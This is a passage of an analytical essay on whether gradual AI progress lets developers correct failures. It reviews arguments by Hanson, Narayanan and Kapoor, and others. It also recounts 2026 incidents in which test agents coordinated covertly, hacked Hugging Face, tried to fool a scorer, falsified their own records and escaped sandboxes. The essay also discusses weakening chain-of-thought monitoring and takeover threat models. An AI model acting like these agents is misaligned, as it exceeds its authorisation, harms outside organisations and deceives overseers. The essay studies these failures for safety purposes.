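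His objection doesn't refute most of OpenAI's case. Earlier experience still has some value after a phase change, and developers can sometimes see one coming, as in the human review example. But phase changes make a good safety record less reassuring, because the record may come from a period when the safeguards faced an easier problem. OpenAI partly concedes this when it warns about alignment by default.

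### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson went further in *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that without a sudden takeoff by a single project, society has little reason to work on AI risk yet.

Hanson compares AI systems with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are much more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet they stay largely under control. Outsiders control them mainly through law, competition, social norms and politics, and rarely by studying their motives or approving their actions in advance. Victims can sue, customers can leave, and other organisations can exclude a rogue one from their coalitions. The people in charge also want to keep control, because they lose their investment and face liability if they fail. Hanson asks why the same arrangements could not keep working when organisations contain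 advanced AI.

He made an exception for a local intelligence explosion, or "foom". In this scenario, a small team and its AI improve the system so quickly that within hours to months it outperforms the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft. Law and competition might not restrain such a system, so safety would depend on its initial design, which people would have to work on beforehand.

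Hanson also thought that work done later would be better informed. In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he argued that resources spent early can't be spent again once the problem is clearer. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and he doubted that people needed to coordinate on anything large in advance. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he complained that others in the field had not engaged with him on the question for years.

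Waiting works if the first clear warning comes early enough for people to find and adopt a remedy. If the warning comes five years before the danger, a remedy that takes three years will be ready in time, but one that takes ten will be too late, however gradual the progress. Hanson's argument therefore depends on danger approaching slowly and on the problem being fairly quick to solve, and he says less about the second condition. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to his post, notes that Paul Christiano doubted foom and understood the case for waiting, but still considered alignment urgent.

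Hanson's argument also rests partly on a value judgement. He recognises that each generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, and that future generations may be artificial. Some people still want humans to keep control, a problem he considers very difficult and "not obviously worth solving". Readers who think people should not lose control to machines, even slowly and legally, will reject this part of his argument even if they agree with everything he says about takeoff.

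His comparison with organisations is weaker where AI differs from people. An organisation depends on employees who can resign, refuse orders or report a crime, and courts can imprison its managers. An organisation staffed mostly by AI would have fewer such employees, and punishment might not deter copies of a program. Still, the comparison shows that a powerful system need not escape control simply because it is more capable than any one person.

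Hanson's argument for waiting has also become weaker. In 2017 he wrote of preparing "many decades or centuries" before the relevant systems existed, when nobody knew how they would work. By late 2026, researchers could study highly capable systems directly and no longer had to guess about the basic design. Since he wanted to postpone the work until there was something to study, his reasoning now supports doing more of it.

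### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed case for a gradual transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at length and answers its main claims one by one.

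Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention from its effects on society. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software to illustrate the stages between the two. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Early users try simple things, and people and organisations change their habits to take full advantage only later. Tests of a model's capability measure the first stage and don't show whether a product is useful. Most of the effects come in the later stages, so a new model need not change much when it appears, even if it deserves to be called AGI. In a separate essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

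Gradual progress could still lead to extraordinary change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be recognisable in 2035, but that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

#### How quickly do people adopt AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed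 two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also slow adoption by requiring evidence before doctors can use a device.

Even where people adopt AI quickly, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubted that generative AI was spreading faster than personal computers had, after adjusting for its lower price and lighter use.

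AI Futures Project replied that this argument relied on the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a prediction tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot for advice today without permission. The group cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also considered working hours a poor measure of AI's influence, because an official could base a national policy on a single conversation with a chatbot.

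The two sets of figures are compatible, because a doctor who consults a chatbot once a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours. The user figures show that formal approval is a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, although most work had not yet changed, as the low hours indicate. Both sets date from before AI agents could complete long tasks, so neither is a good guide to how much people rely on AI in late 2026.

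The group's more important reply is that slow adoption across the economy may not matter. It expects AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to have most of the influence. Laboratories use their own models as soon as they work, face little regulation and know how to get the most from them. Caution in hospitals, for example, does not slow a company that is using AI to build better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment. That is plausible for unemployment, fraud or bad medical advice, but less so for an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, because the developer may be the first to give it tasks. Some of the serious incidents of 2026 began in training or testing, before release.

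#### Are there speed limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI cannot learn some things quickly. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, and more driving supplied data for better software. But that loop took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers could expand testing only a little each round. The same difficulty arises in drug research and economic policy, where an AI system might have to experiment on people to learn more than humans already know. Societies will not allow it to run such experiments as fast as it can design them.

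The AI Futures team replied that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. Current AI needs far more practice because it learns less from each example, but they see no reason why that should remain true. If AI systems learned from as little data as people do, or less, most of the supposed limit would disappear. The team makes the same argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT already had several hundred million conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently might extract a great deal from them without any formal experiment.

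Their answer is convincing about how quickly AI could learn, but less so about how quickly anyone could prove that it works. A system that learned to drive in a day would still have to drive many miles before anyone could confirm that it rarely kills people. A better drug designer would still have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Institutions that require this proof can slow the use of AI even if its abilities improve suddenly. This protection lasts only as long as they require it, and it does not cover fields such as AI research, where developers can test most ideas on a computer.

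AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no single moment when self-improvement begins, but it still expects very fast growth.

#### Resilience in place of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power (the ability to change one's surroundings) matters more than intelligence, and that intelligence brings less power than people fear. AI far surpasses people at chess, but in many real tasks chance limits how well anyone can do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project accepts that some limit exists but asks why it should lie at the human level. It notes that the best human forecasters have improved since the 1980s through better selection and methods.

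If AI will not become overwhelmingly powerful, ordinary safeguards should be enough to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor use fraudulent email as an example. Nobody can build a writing tool that helps with honest messages but never with fraudulent ones, because the two may look the same. The best defences therefore come later, in spam filters, browser warnings and user training. Similarly, organisations can audit an AI system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and give it access only to what it needs.

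They apply this reasoning to catastrophic risks as well. As oliviahelens summarises their policy, governments should build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and try to reduce uncertainty about AI. Drastic measures designed to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The policy is attractive because most of it would help regardless of who is right about takeoff. Better computer security, for example, protects a hospital from human criminals as well as from AI. But resilience does not help with harms people cannot recover from, which are the kind at issue.

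AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give developers time to find something better. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable adversary. Email security works because its designers can trust the spam filter and assume that most attackers have modest resources. An intelligence agency can do neither, so it protects its computers and also takes care to employ loyal people. The group thinks developers of very capable AI are in the agency's position, so they need alignment too.

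The two sides also disagree about how to treat dangers that nobody has yet observed. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would remove little of the uncertainty. AI Futures replies that experts cannot agree on the risk of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. AI Futures also points to early March 2020, when some commentators treated a global pandemic as too speculative to prepare for because it had not yet happened.

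A related complaint is that no evidence could count against some arguments for catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). If nothing that weaker systems do can lower someone's estimate of the danger, gradual progress cannot reassure that person, but the person also cannot cite those systems' misbehaviour as support. This demand for consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is absent, because a prediction that nobody can test in advance may still come true.

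### How often do optimists rely on gradual progress?

Optimists in public debate use the argument from gradual correction less often than its prominence at OpenAI might suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied what guests have said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme popular in the technology industry. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises and conclusion. The September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493 and 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

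The researchers then sorted the arguments by subject. They found 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments about how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge.

| Optimistic argument about takeoff | Number |
|---|---|
| No credible path to superintelligence in the near term | 10 |
| Extinction scenarios rest on simple models that don't fit real AI | 3 |
| Developers add safeguards as they build AI step by step | 2 |
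| Physical limits rule out a fast takeoff and leave time to respond | 2 |
| Other arguments, made once each | 4 |

Only four of the 21 arguments resemble OpenAI's reasoning that a slow approach gives people time to correct mistakes. The ten in the largest group also begin with gradual progress, but they use it as evidence that superintelligence is far away, a forecast that rapid progress could prove wrong even if it stayed smooth. Another 29 optimistic arguments concern whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control. The most common of these, which does not depend on the speed of progress, is that AI will not seek to dominate because it did not evolve by natural selection.

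Speakers often combine such reasons. Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that AGI will come through gradual advances in several abilities, and that engineers will improve safeguards along the way, as they did over decades with jet engines. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. If he is right about that, AI might be safe even after a sudden takeoff, but otherwise his case for safety depends entirely on progress being gradual.

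The counts describe one podcast, whose guests include many researchers and executives and are not a representative sample. Language models did most of the classification, and the counts don't show which arguments are sound. Truong and colleagues also compared 7,477 pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these first disagreements were about cause and effect, and only about 11% were about values. Most of the optimists and pessimists seem to want similar things but to disagree about how AI works.

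### What a slow takeoff makes worse

A longer transition also creates dangers that a short one would avoid, most obviously that more organisations will have powerful AI before anyone reaches superintelligence. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the total risk is 2% with one developer but about 18% with ten. Competition may offset some of this, because several systems of similar strength could keep one another in check, as a few of the optimists on the podcast argued. That helps against an AI that tries to seize power, but less against a mistake that does its damage before anyone can react or a person who uses AI to make a weapon.

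A secret is also harder to keep for ten years than for two weeks. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of having its most advanced model stolen, the chance of theft is about 0.4% during a two-week takeoff and 65% during a ten-year one. A careful developer's lead is therefore worth less in a slow takeoff, unless its security improves along with its models.

Releases can also speed up the race. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effect was to set off competition by drawing money and attention to language models, and to OpenAI in particular. He sees little connection between this effect and whether progress is continuous, which was how OpenAI had explained the disagreement over ChatGPT's release. Competitors can also learn from a released model, for instance by training their own systems on its answers, and releasing models as soon as they are ready puts pressure on other developers to do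 the same. OpenAI's policy of learning from deployment may therefore leave less time to learn.

Governments may join the race too. OpenAI warned that access to AGI will determine economic success, and that authoritarian countries could pull ahead if they use it more effectively. A takeoff lasting ten years, unlike one lasting two weeks, would give most governments time to regulate AI and negotiate with one another, but also to build rival programmes and come to see caution as a military disadvantage.

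People also grow more dependent on AI during a long transition. AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and expected that figure to rise. Mowshowitz argues that even if developers know how to keep AI a tool, competition will push organisations to give it more authority, because those that insist on human approval will fall behind.

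Dependence is a particular problem for iterative deployment, which Mowshowitz supports only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but a pause in training leaves existing products running. A developer that finds a flaw in a system used by a few hundred testers can withdraw it the same day. If hospitals and government departments have reorganised their work around that system, withdrawing it will also cause harm, and the developer will need much stronger evidence of danger before doing so.

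## Have the failures of 2025 and 2026 led to corrections?

According to the case for gradual progress, failures will come early and do limited damage, and later systems will fail less often or less badly. Iterative deployment depends on that improvement, because failures are useful only if people learn from them.

The prediction is supported if developers notice failures themselves, find the cause, and make similar failures rarer in more capable systems. It is undermined if developers learn of failures from the victims, if similar failures recur after each fix, or if detection methods become less effective as systems become more capable.

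The number of reported incidents is weak evidence of whether failures have been corrected, because it depends on how many incidents monitors catch as well as how many occur. Suppose AI systems take 1,000 unauthorised actions in one year and monitors catch 5% of them, producing 50 reports. If the systems take only 400 such actions the next year but better monitors catch half, there will be 200 reports. Reports will have quadrupled even though unauthorised actions fell by 60%. Reports can also fall while unauthorised actions rise, and a year with few reports may only mean that the monitors have stopped working.

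### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks using tools such as a command line. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report also from OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

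The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the named weakness could not be used in the way the task required.

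OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, but agents running on Sol also joined in. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

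The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to give the others information. METR concluded that the group reached some results that no agent could have reached alone.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

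The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions online, in which case keeping answers out of reach would remove much of the temptation. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, agents might behave the same way whenever they believe a hidden scorer determines their success, as one does in much of training.

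METR also found that agents had studied how to alter the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all minor. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

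#### Discovery and cost

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

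According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, citing a later lawsuit, reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

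Shutting everything down took OpenAI longer than finding the cause. It blocked the test on 20 July and believed by the 23rd that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on the 29th it found another version still running.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this a significant loss of control and said that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* presents his remarks alongside a definition adopted by a United Nations scientific panel, which says people have lost control of an autonomous system when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it. OpenAI's report describes something narrower than Russell's phrase suggests, and the company did stop the agents. But for most of two weeks it was unaware of what they were doing and so could not have stopped them.

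### The warnings OpenAI missed

The attack on Hugging Face developed over two months. In May, during training, agents first left notes for one another in shared storage, and OpenAI's staff or systems detected signs of trouble several times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July alert were still unaware of the board |
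| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to agents with administrator access to an internal service | It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board and found a new way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

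This is a problem for the argument from gradual progress, because small failures did come first, but the people who saw them either did not grasp their importance or did not reach those who could act. The July repair addressed the weakness that the agents had used, but not their tendency to look for another.

That tendency has a long history. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system finds an unintended way to earn the reward its training offers. In an OpenAI example from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Developers have understood the problem and worked hard on it ever since. Yet OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during the training of the model behind the attack, and that the training had rewarded it. A failure that was harmless, visible and well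 understood for ten years can therefore still return in a form that harms another company.

OpenAI also found reasons for optimism. The test ran without the protections around its public products, and the company later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests either. When it later ran the current version of the monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own figures, and a monitor improved with knowledge of an incident ought to do well on that incident. Still, they suggest that much of the failure in July came from not using safeguards OpenAI already had.

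METR's work cannot settle how well the repairs address the cause. It did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

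### Other developers

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, the Anadolu Agency reported. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, a malicious software package made by the model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases in July and August across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents left a test environment and reached an outside organisation.

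Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The study is useful because it reports the total number of runs, whereas company disclosures give the number of failures without the number of occasions on which an agent could have failed. An 8% rate in a test is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use, but it makes it hard to blame every failure on one unusual model at one company.

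### Pauses and further escapes

In its research clusters, OpenAI first responded by halting any work that let advanced models run code or use tools to reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra*.

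During the pause, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. In the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, if staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

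The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report of California's later complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, detection had become much faster, since about ten weeks had passed between the first note in May and the discovery in July. The response was still too slow, because the August rules should have led to a pause in about an hour.

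OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, according to the statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In the most significant change, its leading models now train with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company attributes the decision to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

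Training offline is a real correction and should prevent many repeats of the September incident. But it works by removing the opportunity to misbehave, so it doesn't show whether the models would still misbehave if they could. That will matter again when OpenAI releases agents that can use the internet, which customers want.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer finding a fault before release and holding back a valuable product because of it.

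More failures came to light that autumn. Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were working through a very large backlog of incidents. In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

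These discoveries show that the Hugging Face attack was the visible part of a larger problem. They don't show that OpenAI's models were behaving worse in October than in July, because many came from the company's review of past activity. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

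A correction for one failure may also have caused another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

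### Promises, politics and law

Anthropic's record shows that a company's promises may be a poor guide to what it will do. In February 2026, it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 31 August, it announced that it had paused some work, halting outside hacking tests and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic could still show restraint without the pledge, but the pause covered only part of its work, and nothing obliges the company to do the same again when stopping would set it back further.

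In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace would do the most to relieve the pressure to race, but it requires the cooperation of rival companies and governments.

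In November, OpenAI began a pilot that gives four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more than outsiders usually see. Inc. Russia notes that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

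The federal response was voluntary as well. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that no court can enforce it.

State governments applied more pressure. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California sued the company. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI made only 27 incidents public but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant and a court order to end what it calls a public nuisance.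 OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published its findings, and that the suit singles out one company for a problem the whole industry faces. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The penalties would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size even if the court counted thousands of violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more, because the company could not abandon the changes under pressure from a competitor. A suit over disclosed failures may also lead companies to disclose less. METR acknowledged that a similar concern, about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers, had influenced how it drafted its own report.

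### The judgement of OpenAI's chief scientist

The most informative assessment of whether corrections are keeping up comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the company's methods have improved but may not be improving fast enough. He wrote the essay, published on 6 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

Pachocki starts from the fact that nobody can fully describe how a trained model works. Large training runs are experiments. The results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and they become harder to interpret as models improve. A system does not have to match people at everything to become dangerous, only surpass them at enough things, and he thinks hacking is already becoming one of them.

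Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which a model tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, in which it acts on sound principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. Value alignment is harder because it depends on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to cases that training did not cover. He also wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

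Developers have two main ways to train for this, and he describes weaknesses in both. They can reward good behaviour directly, which works well on average but depends on training covering the right situations. The Hugging Face agents broke into computers while keeping to a rule against manipulating people, although hacking and manipulation both went against the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can also build on good patterns in the text a model first learns from, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its apparently good reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal.

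He still reports progress. Astra benefits from methods that OpenAI had worked on for a long time, and he considers it "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. He doubts whether alignment will improve enough to stay ahead of general ability.

He worries more about checking models for bad intentions. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or penalising that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

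Investigators could explain the Hugging Face attack in such detail largely because the agents had written out what they were doing and why. OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the attack early also relies on that written reasoning. A later model might leave a poorer record of a similar attack, making it harder to detect and learn from. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with detectors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI's new monitoring already does this to some extent, but he presents the approach as research in progress.

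He calls the need for powerful, aligned AI to secure computers and defend against hostile agents the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but he does not think it justifies racing at all costs. He wants shared safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

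Pachocki has access to evidence that outsiders lack, and much of what he says is inconvenient for his employer. However, he gives no measurements of how far monitoring has weakened, so readers have to trust his account of the trend. OpenAI might also benefit from rules that slow its rivals. He says that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks nobody is prepared for this development, and he wants governments to relieve the competitive pressure behind it.

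### Two readings of the record

Several events support the view that gradual correction works. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, and its victim contained it within days. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account, let outsiders investigate, stopped profitable work and accepted a permanent cost for monitoring. Two months later, according to the state suing it, the company noticed a much smaller escape within minutes. It then withheld a model that failed its tests. If AGI had arrived in a single jump, developers would have had none of this practice.

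A pessimist can cite many of the same events. OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and learned the full extent of the problem only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Agents found a new route within days of the July repair, and another agent escaped in September after two months of work on security. Monitoring of written reasoning is becoming less reliable just as more depends on it. Most of the restraint came from companies that could reverse it whenever they chose. One of OpenAI's two main pauses in training lasted only two weeks and the other only 11 days, although it held back its largest planned run for longer.

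OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The phrase fits, but it would fit better if the agents had been trying to seize power for their own ends. Both investigations found that they were trying to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents had already begun to study how to falsify their own records, and agents like these may soon become harder to catch.

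So far, failures have come early enough to survive, as the first half of the prediction said, but the second half has less support. Developers now detect failures faster and have made them harder for models to commit, but there is much less evidence that developers have changed what the models will try to do. Astra may be an exception, since Pachocki says it is better aligned, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

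OpenAI and the UK institute could both provide better evidence. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. If OpenAI published the results for each new model with the extra safeguards removed, outsiders could see whether the tendency itself was shrinking. The UK institute could repeat its study with many more runs, since a fall from 10 cases in 122 to five could easily be luck.

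Monitoring needs to be tested separately. Independent evaluators could plant known misbehaviour in the records of successive models and measure how much of it the monitors find, including when the written reasoning gives no clue. The Decoder reports that METR has also proposed that outside investigators ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. Such an investigation might take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company's systems.

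It is hardest to test in advance whether companies will keep making corrections when doing so sets them back further. The pauses of 2026 delayed OpenAI by weeks, while its main competitor was also slowing some of its work. A pause of several months while a rival pressed ahead would be much stronger evidence that developers act on what they learn.

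## Does gradual progress remove the need to get alignment right the first time?

Developers could learn from the failures of 2025 and 2026 because everyone survived them. At some point an AI system may be able to disempower humanity if it tries, and from then on people will be safe only if it chooses not to. Writers on AI risk call the first time a system has this ability the "first critical try". A developer that has found and fixed a hundred failures in weaker systems still has to succeed on that try, because nobody would be able to learn from a takeover or correct it afterward.

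The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Carlsmith quotes the central passage in his 2024 essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from systems too weak to kill them, but says they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thinks that if they could go back in time four years after each such mistake and try again, they would find out which ideas worked within a hundred years. That would give them about 25 attempts, and he expects them to get only one. He therefore considers alignment solvable in principle and doubts only that anyone will solve it in time.

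### What people can learn beforehand

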